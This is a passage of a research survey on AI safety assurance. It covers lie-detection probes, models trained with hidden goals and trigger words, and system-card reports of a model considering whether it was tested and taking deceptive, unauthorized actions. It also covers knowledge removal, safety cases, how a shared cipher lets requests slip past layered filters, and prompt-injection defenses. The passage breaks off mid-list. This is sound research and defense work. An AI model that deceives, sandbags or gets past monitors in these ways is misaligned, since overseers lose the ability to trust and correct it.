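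A probe trained on one model family can't be applied directly to another family's activations, which may differ in length. Nyoma therefore ran 48 neutral prompts through every model and described each activation by its similarity to the activations for those prompts. With this description, probes trained on one family detected lies in another with an average AUROC of 0.933. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, a probe trained on English lies about capital cities scored 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German.

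However, the probes may have detected the story rather than the lie, since the honest prompts had no story. Nyoma tested this with a bluffing game in which the model had to make the user believe something false. Probes trained on one kind of lie in one model family and tested on the other kind in another family averaged 0.821, well above chance, but both kinds of prompt ask for a falsehood as part of a game. Nyoma also padded the honest prompts to the same length as the lying ones. Scores across languages stayed perfect, but transfer to or from Phi-3, one of the three families, broke down, with one score falling from 0.96 to nearly 0. Nyoma couldn't tell whether prompt length had inflated the original scores or the padding had disturbed Phi-3.

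In another experiment, Nyoma tried to separate lying from simply being wrong. One GPT-2 model learned to give correct answers normally and wrong ones after a trigger word, while another learned only the wrong answers. Nyoma measured how much of the structure in each model's activations lies outside the eight strongest patterns. This measure was more than twice as high in the model that had also learned the correct answers. But that model's prompts contained the trigger word, and the number of patterns can't exceed the number of tokens, so one or two extra tokens in a short question could raise the measure considerably.

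### Is the probe reading the truth?

Jayabahu mainly studies how a probe can be perfectly accurate on honest answers and still fail on lies. In the study's game, the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true bit and tell a rival the opposite.

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the true bit always matches the answer the task requires. The training data then can't show which of the two the probe detects. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

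The two differ in conversations with rivals. Here are four invented conversations, with scores from a probe that is meant to score higher when the true bit is 1.

| Conversation with a rival | True bit | Answer the task asks for | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

There are four ways to pair a conversation whose true bit is 1 (A or B) with one whose true bit is 0 (C or D). The probe ranks the first above the second only when it compares B with C, so its AUROC as a truth detector is 1/4. As a detector of the answer the task asks for, it should rank C and D above A and B. It does this in the other three pairs, so its AUROC is 3/4. The two figures add up to exactly 1 whatever the scores are, because every pair that counts against the probe under one reading counts in its favour under the other. (A tie counts as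 half under both.)

Jayabahu found an extreme case in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, after rewarding it for lying to rivals until it always did. At the final layer, probes trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 as truth detectors, averaged over three training runs, and so 0.994 as detectors of the requested answer. Probes trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations. Without that second result, someone might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

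This remedy requires labelled lies, which a developer won't have if nobody has yet caught the model lying. The mixed training set was also about twice as large, which may explain part of the improvement. Since the prompt stated the bit, the probe may have detected a leftover copy of it. Jayabahu checked this with a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached perfect accuracy only in deeper layers, which is hard to explain as copying.

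Testing a probe on honest answers can reveal little about how it performs elsewhere. Jayabahu compared two probes for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, both trained on conversations with allies but under different system prompts. Both correctly classified every honest answer in a held-out test, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals.

### Helping probes transfer

A probe may fail on a new kind of lie because it has learned incidental features of its training examples. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried to remove those features. They trained probes on role-play scenarios in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and tested them on other kinds of deception, including sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

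Yoo and Skapars found the 100 directions along which the training activations varied most. They then used a language model to rate whether the contrast between the examples at the two ends of each direction would carry over to other situations. They kept the 19 directions with the highest ratings and trained a new probe on those alone.

| Test | AUROC of the ordinary probe | With the 19 chosen directions | With the best directions found using test examples |
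|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The last column shows that the activations contained much more useful information than the ordinary probe had found. But someone looking for a new kind of deception can't choose directions this way, because the method requires labelled examples of that deception.

The results are also evidence against a single signature of deception. The best sets for three tests had between 7 and 14 directions each, and only five directions appeared in more than one set.

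Mahadik and Skapars had the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations for each character and found the three directions along which the characters differed most, which let them describe each response with three numbers. They then tested probes on ten datasets, five about deception and five about sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. Probes trained on the three numbers transferred better than ordinary probes between most pairs of datasets within each group. The gains were largest where ordinary probes did worst, and transfer got worse for some pairs where it was already good. Results were broadly similar for an 8-billion-parameter model.

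### Probes on the largest open models

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used much more data and much larger models, including Kimi K3 and a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters. They collected 163,016 conversations, half of which end in a statement that the model should know is false. In many, the user follows an answer by asking something like "Did you answer accurately?" The replies include both true and false ones after honest answers and after deceptive answers, so a probe can't do well just by detecting the earlier lie or the word "yes". This should reduce the kind of ambiguity that Jayabahu describes.

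Researchers tested the probes on models that used software tools. Some of the models were told to carry out a hidden side task. After each step, the researchers inserted a question about whether the model had done anything it wasn't asked to do, and the probe read the activations for the answer. On two collections of tasks, the best probes scored 0.987 and 0.980. The best language-model monitors that read only the actions scored 0.977 and 0.976, and cost much more to run. The probes' scores on the first collection were still rising when the training data ran out.

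Hollinsworth and colleagues also studied eight versions of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The same denial can be a lie from one version and true from another, so a monitor can't distinguish the two from the text alone. The probes scored between 0.904 and 0.997 on five versions, but 0.83, 0.81 and 0.63 on the other three. For comparison, the researchers asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and measured how likely it was to admit a lie. The median score for this method was 0.913, about the same as the probes' 0.908.

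One of the eight versions steered customers towards a fictional cloud provider, but only when the system prompt said the user was an enterprise customer. With that prompt, the probe caught 94% of the false denials with a false-alarm rate of 2%. When the system prompt said the user was on the free plan, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may, in a sense, not believe it has the goal when the user is on the free plan. An auditor who tested the model only as a free user would probably have found nothing wrong, even though the weights were the same.

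### Lying on request and lying for a purpose

In most of these experiments, researchers told or trained the models to lie. The greater worry is strategic deception, in which a model misleads people to achieve an aim of its own. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have enough clear examples of strategic deception to test a detector on.

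Smith and colleagues give several examples that are hard to label. In one benchmark, the model is told that it is a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave false assurances, but it also described its posture and facial expression, as if it were writing fiction. In another test, a user says that a correct answer will help them make a bioweapon. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 often gave a wrong answer and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, which a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to do. A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, they found it very hard to get the model to say otherwise, so its false statements about its identity may have been sincere.

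An alternative is to detect statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its purpose in making them. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, a 2026 study of eight earlier probes, notes that some so-called deception probes were trained to do this. A strategic deceiver can mislead people without saying anything false, but an investigator could ask follow-up questions that force it to confess or lie. Smith and colleagues think this approach could be useful, but it still requires knowing what the model believes.

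Hollinsworth and colleagues have some evidence from lies that models weren't instructed to tell. They asked Chinese models politically sensitive questions and compared clearly false answers with clearly truthful ones. All the probes scored at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. These lies are more natural than role-play, but they may be habits from training, since a model can learn to repeat an official position without planning to mislead anyone.

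### What a readable signal proves

Even a probe that detected every known lie would show only that the activations contain information about lying, not that the model uses this information to lie.

Researchers can test for that by adding the probe's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, and seeing whether the behaviour changes. When Nyoma added the lying direction during eight honest answers, none became a plausible lie. Subtracting it during eight lies didn't restore the truth in any of them. In the Gemma model that always lied to rivals, Jayabahu's mixed-probe direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, although the probe read the true bit perfectly.

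In a version of Gemma that lied on instruction, the direction from the less accurate probe influenced the answers more than the direction from the mixed probe. Even that influence may have come from pushing the model towards answering "1", whether or not "1" was true. Erasing one direction stopped refusal, but these probe studies haven't shown that deception is localized in this way, so they can't show that it is separable.

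A low score is even harder to interpret. Smith and colleagues imagine a model that is a huge table of stored responses, some of them lies. Nothing inside it would distinguish the lies from the other entries. They also describe a chess program that often plays a particular kind of attack but may have no part that represents it, because each move comes out of a general search. If deception can arise in a similar way, there may be no component whose inactivity rules it out. Basing a guarantee of honesty on the probe's signal would require proving that the later layers can't produce a lie while the signal is low, which good test scores don't do.

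### Can interpretability rule deception out?

Some people hope that looking inside models will eventually provide that assurance. In a 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that it might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks and find out what dangerous knowledge a model has. Some argue that it could also help detect deception, because a capable AI could easily say whatever people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes.

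Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to accept this argument but rejects it in the 2025 post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Nanda argues that current tools miss things because of superposition and their own errors. It is especially hard to prove that something is absent, since researchers may have overlooked it. A very capable model might also learn to hide its intentions from the tools. Nanda thinks behavioural tests have equally serious problems, and recommends combining many imperfect methods.

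One reader replied that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they would not need to prove that the rest contained no deceptive circuit, because they could run only the part they understood. Using a circuit in place of the whole network is a good answer in principle. But another reader said that existing explanations account for no more than about 20% to 50% of the small parts they describe. Nanda added that even the 99.9% might include many rules of thumb that make sense individually but have unexpected effects together.

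The work of Hollinsworth and colleagues is a stronger reply because it comes from very large models and situations unlike the training data. In the same discussion, Nanda wrote that it would be a shock if probes could detect things with more than 99% confidence in unfamiliar situations on new generations of models. Hollinsworth and colleagues haven't reached that standard. A probe with an AUROC of 0.997 still missed 6% of the false denials at a 2% false-alarm rate, and the results for some other hidden goals were much worse. They also trained new probes for each model. The results suggest that probes can be very useful monitors. Nanda doesn't dispute this, and told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, about having become "a big convert to probes". In the same interview, Nanda said that neither interpretability nor anything else can guarantee that a model isn't deceptive.

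### What frontier developers report

Some of the evidence closest to real use comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's abilities and safety tests. For Anthropic's 2026 card on Claude Mythos Preview, a model of undisclosed size, researchers examined the model's internals with a sparse dictionary trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the card. The dictionary's features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". *Section 4b*, from the same notes, describes an automated system that also searched samples of the model's training transcripts for features linked to deception and other concerns.

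Failure First's analysis of the card reports that features for concealment and manipulation were often active while the model broke rules, even when its written reasoning gave no clear sign of this. In about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, the researchers found internal evidence that the model was considering whether it was being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* adds that early versions of the model took deceptive and unauthorized actions while pursuing goals set by users.

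These cases are more worrying than role-play because the models had not been told to hide anything, and they suggest that internal monitoring can detect things missing from the written reasoning. But these accounts of the card don't say how often such features are active during honest behaviour or how often a model deceives someone while they are inactive, and a guarantee would need both numbers. The labels are also interpretations, so a feature called "concealment" might respond to the subject of hiding things as well as to the model's own attempts to hide them.

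Anthropic's overall judgement still depends heavily on what models do. In a later card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

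## Can a model be trained so that safety sits in known parts?

If ordinary training spreads a behaviour over many shared parts, developers can change the training so that each part has fewer connections, or so that certain knowledge ends up in parts they chose in advance.

### Keeping most weights at zero

Ordinary transformers are dense, meaning almost none of their weights are zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe models they trained at OpenAI in which most weights are zero. After each training step, their program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. Training starts with a dense model, and the program gradually keeps fewer weights, down to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily take part in many calculations at once, which discourages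 superposition.

The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that still did the task well when they fixed everything outside the circuit at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the text. These components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Having so few connections is useful for verification, because a weight of zero is zero on every input. A verifier would still have to show that the remaining connections never interfere, but there are only 32 of them.

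Understanding a circuit can also help researchers predict its failures. Another model computes how many brackets to close by averaging a signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. They were right, and very long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep the circuits simple in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists both problems.

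They suggest using a sparse model to explain a dense one instead. They trained a four-layer sparse model alongside a four-layer dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. They propose doing this for narrow subjects such as refusal or deception, but tested only coding tasks. A guarantee would also need a bound on the translation error, the same difficulty BlockCert has with its replacement blocks.

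### Small circuits can be wrong

A small circuit may not describe what the model really does. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a 2026 replication on simple English sentences, confirms that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But the same search also found a circuit for the nonsense task of following a man's name with "is" and a woman's name with "when". The circuit had only about 30 nodes and was right more than 95% of the time. The model had no reason to learn this task, so the search probably assembled the circuit from parts that normally do something else.

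In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The search used only sentences about one man and one woman, where choosing the opposite of the second person's gender also works. Many of the resulting circuits used that shortcut and failed when both people had the same gender. The full model was right in 81% of those cases, so it can't have relied on the shortcut. The replication attributes the problem to the search method, not sparse training. It also set the removed parts to zero instead of their averages, which may have made the circuits less accurate. A proof over a whole region of inputs, like those of Hadad and colleagues, would rule out such circuits if the region included sentences about two people of the same gender.

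In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) remove one weight at a time without first choosing a task. They ask a language model to describe the text on which the removal matters, then test that description on new text. To pass, a description must account for at least three quarters of the weight's effect without covering more than half of all text. Descriptions passed reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled in one of OpenAI's sparse models and about 10% in another sparse model. The rate was 1.5% in a matching dense model and 0.4% in a dense model with 70 million parameters. Sparse training helps, but about 85% of the weights sampled in the first model still have no reliable description, and a proof has to account for such weights too.

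### Steering knowledge into parts that can be deleted

A less ambitious aim is to put one kind of knowledge where a developer can delete it. During training, each piece of text produces a gradient, which shows how to change every weight to predict that text better. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to block some of these changes depending on the text. The paper applied this method to a model with 0.7 billion parameters, directing what the model learned from 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", into 80 MLP units in each of the first eight layers. Removing those units raised the model's prediction error by 0.182 on text about hazardous biology and by 0.032 on general web text, even after some retraining on virology.

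Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed this method further in work with Anthropic. They reserve a few attention heads and MLP units for the hazardous subject and treat each piece of training text in one of three ways:

1. If its label says it is hazardous, only the reserved weights learn from it.
2. If its label says it is harmless, the program switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
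3. If it has no clear label, the whole model learns from it as usual.

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

Labelling is never perfect, so Shilov and colleagues tested what happens when some hazardous text is left unlabelled. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories, treated Spanish as the hazard, and left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. They attribute this to the reserved weights, which already handle Spanish and so also absorb most of what the model learns from unlabelled Spanish.

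In their largest test, they removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. This hurt general performance as much as cutting training compute by 5% or 6% would (they give both figures). They then tried to restore the biology with further training. A model treated with RMU, a standard method for removing knowledge after training, caught up with the untreated model after 13 million tokens of biology. With the new method, this took 92 million tokens, about two thirds of the biology in the original training data. A model that had never been trained on articles about biology or related sciences needed the same amount.

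### Modules for separate subjects

The largest experiments so far are by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, who trained models with up to 5 billion parameters. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to every MLP for each hazardous subject. The output of the enlarged MLP is

*E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*) + … + *m*ₙ*E*ₙ(*h*)

where *h* is the input, *E*₁ is the main MLP, the other *E*s are the modules, and each *m* is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. An operator could switch the virology module on for a vetted laboratory and leave it off for everyone else.

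Roland and colleagues measure a model's ability in a subject by comparing it with an ordinary model at different stages of training. A score of 0.6 on virology means that the model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. They trained 800-million-parameter models on general text and four specialist subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language). Switching off GRAM's module for a subject worked about as well as training a separate model without that subject. GRAM used no more training compute than one ordinary model, while five separate models would use five times as much. When half the training data had no labels, GRAM's average score on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for models trained on filtered data (lower means better removal).

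The results held for models with up to 5 billion parameters, although Roland and colleagues trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes. They measured only how well the models predict text, not whether the models can help with a dangerous task. They also didn't test the models after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, says it has not tested GRAM at frontier scale or used it in any Claude model.

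### Safety training that avoids general ability

Other researchers leave the model's structure alone and restrict how safety training may change it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, start from the observation that safety training often makes models less useful. Let *g* be the gradient from the safety data. They also compute gradients from about 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones, and turn these into two directions, *u*₁ and *u*₂, of length 1 and at right angles to each other. They then remove the part of *g* that lies along either direction:

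*g*′ = *g* − (*g* · *u*₁)*u*₁ − (*g* · *u*₂)*u*₂

A very small step along *g*′ should leave the errors on the helpful and truthful examples almost unchanged. For example, if *g* is (3, 4) and the only protected direction is (1, 0), then *g*′ is (0, 4).

The table compares two models before safety training, after ordinary safety training and after the restricted kind. Higher scores are better.

| Model and training | Resisting harmful requests | Following instructions | Short factual questions | Exam questions |
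|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 44.8 | 64.3 | 3.3 | 73.5 |
| Ordinary | 95.5 | 51.9 | 0.5 | 72.1 |
| Restricted | 97.1 | 64.0 | 3.0 | 70.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 56.6 | 67.3 | 1.9 | 71.1 |
| Ordinary | 99.9 | 43.3 | 0.3 | 69.0 |
| Restricted | 94.5 | 57.7 | 3.3 | 70.0 |

The restriction restored nearly all of Qwen's lost ability to follow instructions without making the model less safe on this test, though its exam score fell further. Llama recovered less of that ability and became somewhat less safe. On another safety test, Llama scored 46 with restricted training and 59 with ordinary training. In one comparison, restricted training took about 60% longer than ordinary training.

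Ponkshe and colleagues found no region of the weights that serves safety alone. I don't see a conflict between what they measured and what these results measure, because the restriction blocks only two directions among billions.

 

Sun and colleagues' method removes the overlap between ordinary safety updates and directions that matter for general ability, so it helps only because that overlap exists. The protected directions also shift as the model changes. When Sun and colleagues computed them only once, at the start, the model scored no better on factual questions than it did with ordinary training. The method therefore makes the model safer with less damage to its general ability, but the finished model may still use the same weights for safety and for everything else.

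The protection also holds only near the current weights. Suppose the error on some useful task is *x* + 5*y*², where *x* and *y* are two weights that are both currently 0. The gradient points along *x*, so the method treats changes to *y* as harmless. Changing *y* by 0.1 adds only 0.05 to the error, but changing it by 1 adds 5. Sun and colleagues say that their result doesn't guarantee either safety or general ability.

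### A definition of a decomposable network

None of these methods comes with a test of whether a network has really come apart into separate components. In April 2026, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, proposed one for classifiers, which are networks that sort inputs into categories. They build one component per category by switching off parts of the original network, and let the component with the highest score decide. The network counts as decomposable if it meets three conditions:

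- The components together give the same answer as the original on at least 90% of the inputs where the original was least decisive.
- No two components share more than half of the parts they use between them.
- Each component leaves out at least 30% of the original.

The first condition focuses on close calls because a small change to the network is most likely to alter the answer there. The second rules out the trivial solution of using nearly the same parts in every component. One standard pruning method disagreed with the original network on only 1% of close calls, but its components shared 99% of their parts.

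Lee and colleagues tested BERT-small, a language transformer with roughly 30 million parameters. It met all three conditions when sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, with 5% disagreement and at most 36% overlap. It failed when sorting news into four categories, with 21% disagreement. Two image classifiers also failed. Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers can be decomposed and vision models can't, but one success in two language tasks is weak evidence for that conclusion.

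The definition doesn't cover models that generate text, and no such model has met it. One could treat each possible next token as a category, but a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens would then require 160,000 components. The 90% threshold would also be far too low for safety. A decomposition could pass even if it got one in ten of the close calls between refusing and complying wrong, and those close calls are where an attacker would look for a jailbreak.

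### Why missing knowledge is easier to check

Removing a capability is probably easier to certify than confining a disposition such as honesty to one part of a model. Once a developer has deleted a virology module, no prompt can make the model use it. The rest of the model may still contain some virology knowledge, and testers can investigate how much by trying to restore it. Knowledge that was only suppressed returns after a little training, as happened with the unlearning method RMU. Testers can also compare the model with one that was never trained on the hazardous text.

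Honesty has no comparable test. Someone would have to show that the part responsible for honesty works in every context and that no other part ever overrides it. Deleting a "deception module" is unpromising because deceiving people draws on an understanding of what they believe, which a model also needs for teaching or writing fiction. Lies are also hard to label, and the routing methods rely on labelled text.

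Another advantage of removal is that it doesn't depend on the model's dispositions. A model that lacks the details of a pathogen can't reveal them, even if a jailbreak stops it from refusing.

But failing to restore knowledge doesn't prove that it is gone, and the training record provides only limited evidence that it is. In Roland and colleagues' 800-million-parameter models, the main weights also learned from about half of the batches of hazardous text, because this improved performance when the modules were on. Shilov and colleagues' method more strictly limits which weights labelled text can change, but unlabelled text can still change any weight.

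### When the knowledge comes back

The case for removing knowledge from a model is weakest when someone can put it back. Roland and colleagues gave their simulated attacker about half a million tokens per subject, and they expect that more tokens would restore some of the ability, even in a model trained on filtered data. Anyone who has a model's weights can try this, but the developer of a closed model can prevent it by controlling who may train the model further.

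A user can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to this, as data filtering is. A reader of the post about GRAM by Roland and colleagues asked whether removal will still be useful once models can keep learning or work out what they are missing. Someone replied that it will, because a developer can monitor what users supply and because reading millions of tokens of virology is expensive. That is reasonable for a closed model, but monitoring makes safety depend on a judge again.

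Knowledge that the model infers from permitted subjects is harder to deal with. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to random guessing, so much of the ability remained. The filter may have missed some documents, but the model probably inferred part of what remained from general science. Harmless facts can combine in the same way as Spera's capabilities.

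This problem gets worse as models grow. Roland and colleagues note that larger GRAM models were better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, even though their scores fell relative to ordinary models of the same size. If a certain level of skill in virology is dangerous, a large enough model might reach it without its virology module. A certificate of removal would therefore have to state how much text the attacker had and which tools the model could use, and testers would have to repeat the tests for every more capable model.

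## What is a partial guarantee worth?

A bound on one prompt, or a certificate that someone has deleted a virology module, doesn't show that a model is safe to release. In industries where failures can kill people, engineers support release decisions with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### From evidence to a top claim

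A safety case begins with a top claim, such as "this signalling system fails dangerously at most once in a billion demands". Engineers divide the claim into subclaims, give evidence for each, and state the assumptions under which the subclaims together imply the top claim. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can then look for the weakest step.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) use "assurance" only where someone can justify a limit on how often a system fails. Making the system more reliable isn't enough. For computer-controlled machinery, the limit is typically less than one failure in a billion demands. Testing alone can't support such a figure, so engineers also need a nearly complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody can currently understand a neural network that well, and they call proposals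 for "Guaranteed Safe AI" speculative.

A safety case can also rest on tests. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, from Google DeepMind, gives an example about scheming, in which a model knowingly and deceptively pursues an aim that its developer doesn't share. The researchers argue that a scheming model needs to work out facts about its deployment and find ways around oversight. They test Gemini models of undisclosed size for both abilities, and conclude that a model that fails the tests very likely can't scheme successfully once deployed.

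The argument requires no proof about any part of the model, but it holds only if real scheming is at least as hard as the tests and the model did not fail them on purpose. Once models improve enough to pass the tests, the argument no longer applies, and developers need a different reason to trust them.

### A safety case for refusing hazardous help

Nobody can support the claim "this model will not give hazardous help", because a model that samples its responses almost never gives any response zero probability. A more realistic top claim is "when a user of this service asks for hazardous help, the chance of getting it is at most one in a million". The table outlines the main subclaims for a model that runs on the developer's own computers behind an output filter.

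| Subclaim | Best support today | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The service runs the weights and settings that the developer tested | Proof | Digital fingerprints of the files |
| No response reaches a user unless the filter accepts it | Proof | Ordinary verification of a short program |
| On one given prompt, the model rarely writes something the judge rejects | Proof, but only for loose limits | Single-prompt bounds for models of up to 70 billion parameters |
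| The same holds across the hazardous prompts people usually send | Measurement | Samples of prompts and responses |
| The filter recognizes harmful responses | Measurement | People's checks of its verdicts |
| New attacks work no better than known ones | Assumption | Past attempts to break the model |
| The model and the filter don't fail for the same reason | Assumption | Little direct evidence |
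| Users can't combine harmless answers into hazardous help | Assumption | None in general, given Spera's theorem |

Most of the proofs concern the software around the model. Even the fingerprints depend on the unproved cryptographic assumption that nobody can make two different files with the same fingerprint. Every subclaim about recognizing harm depends on measurement, and an attacker would probably target the three assumptions.

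A sketch like this can show where more proof would add little. As long as the developer has to assume that new attacks work no better than old ones, a tighter bound for single prompts would hardly strengthen the safety case. Testing the model and the filter together might strengthen it a lot.

### Multiplying miss rates

Suppose a hazardous request has to get past an input check, the model's own refusal and an output filter, and each of the three misses 1 case in 100. If the misses are independent, all three miss the same case once in a million:

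1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

If nobody knows how the misses are related, the only guarantee is 1 in 100, because all three checks might miss exactly the same cases. The correct formula for the combined rate is

*m*₁ × *m*₂ × *m*₃

where *m*₁ is the share of all cases that the first check misses, *m*₂ is the share of *those* cases that the second misses, and *m*₃ is the share of what remains that the third misses. Using 1 in 100 for all three assumes that a request that fooled one check is no more likely than any other to fool the next. That is doubtful when the checks learned from similar examples.

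Even a rare weakness shared by all the checks can make the combined miss rate much higher than the product of their individual rates. Suppose three checks each miss 1% of requests, and 1 request in 1,000 uses a cipher that none of them can read. Each check then misses about 0.9% of the other requests. If those misses are independent, all three checks miss the same request less than once in a million cases. The combined miss rate is therefore almost exactly 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the 1 in 1,000,000 that multiplying the individual rates would give. Adding a fourth check that can't read the cipher would leave the rate at 1 in 1,000.

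Developers can avoid guessing by testing all the checks together. If they send 10,000 hazardous requests through the whole system and none succeeds, the same formula as for a single prompt puts the combined rate below about 1 in 1,900. That would rule out a shared weakness affecting 1 in 1,000 requests of the kind tested, but wouldn't support a claim of one in a million. The bound also wouldn't apply to an attacker who discovers the cipher, because they will use it in every request.

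Extra checks also produce more false alarms. If each of the three checks wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, together they may block up to 3%.

### Probes in a working product

Google has added activation probes to public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports how such probes performed on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose size Google hasn't disclosed. The probes read activations from a middle layer as the model processes a prompt.

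A standard linear probe averages its scores over every token, so a short attack in a long document has little effect on the result. The probe Kramár and colleagues chose takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest one. They trained it only on short prompts, because training a similar probe on long ones cost 22 times as much. The table compares both probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which they asked to classify the same prompts.

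| Type of prompt | Linear probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks: missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long inputs: missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that build up over several turns: missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks: missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks that a model rewrote as stories: missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
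| Short harmless questions about security: flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary short harmless prompts: flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The chosen probe did about as well overall as the language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. That is a valuable result for a product with heavy traffic, but none of these miss rates is close to one in a million.

Kramár and colleagues counted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because real attacks are very rare. If 1 request in 10,000 were an attack, a million requests would include 100 attacks. The chosen probe would catch about 91 of them if they were all short, but it would also flag about 7,000 harmless requests.

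They therefore combined the probe with the language model, using the probe's verdict when its score was very high or very low and sending the other 8% or so of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. In their tests, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using the language model every time, though the margins of error were wide.

This design saves money, but it doesn't give the protection of two independent layers. If a service blocked a prompt whenever either the probe or the language model flagged it, it would miss about 8.8% of the attacks rewritten as stories if the two components' errors were independent, and at most 20.7% whatever the dependence. In the combined system, the language model never receives an attack that the probe confidently accepts. The system could therefore miss more attacks than the language model would alone, so a certificate for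 the language model's miss rate wouldn't apply to the combined system.

Kramár and colleagues also say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, and they cite research arguing that doing so may be impossible. A developer could use the probes' measured rates in a safety case for ordinary misuse, but would still have to make assumptions about determined attackers.

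### Proving limits on an agent's actions

Guarantees can be much stronger when they concern what software does with a model's output. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) protects agents against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a document or web page that an agent reads. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains how it works. Suppose a user asks an assistant to email some minutes to a colleague whose address is in a shared document.

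1. A privileged language model, which sees the user's request but not the document, writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python.
2. A quarantined language model, which can't use any tools, reads the document and extracts the address.
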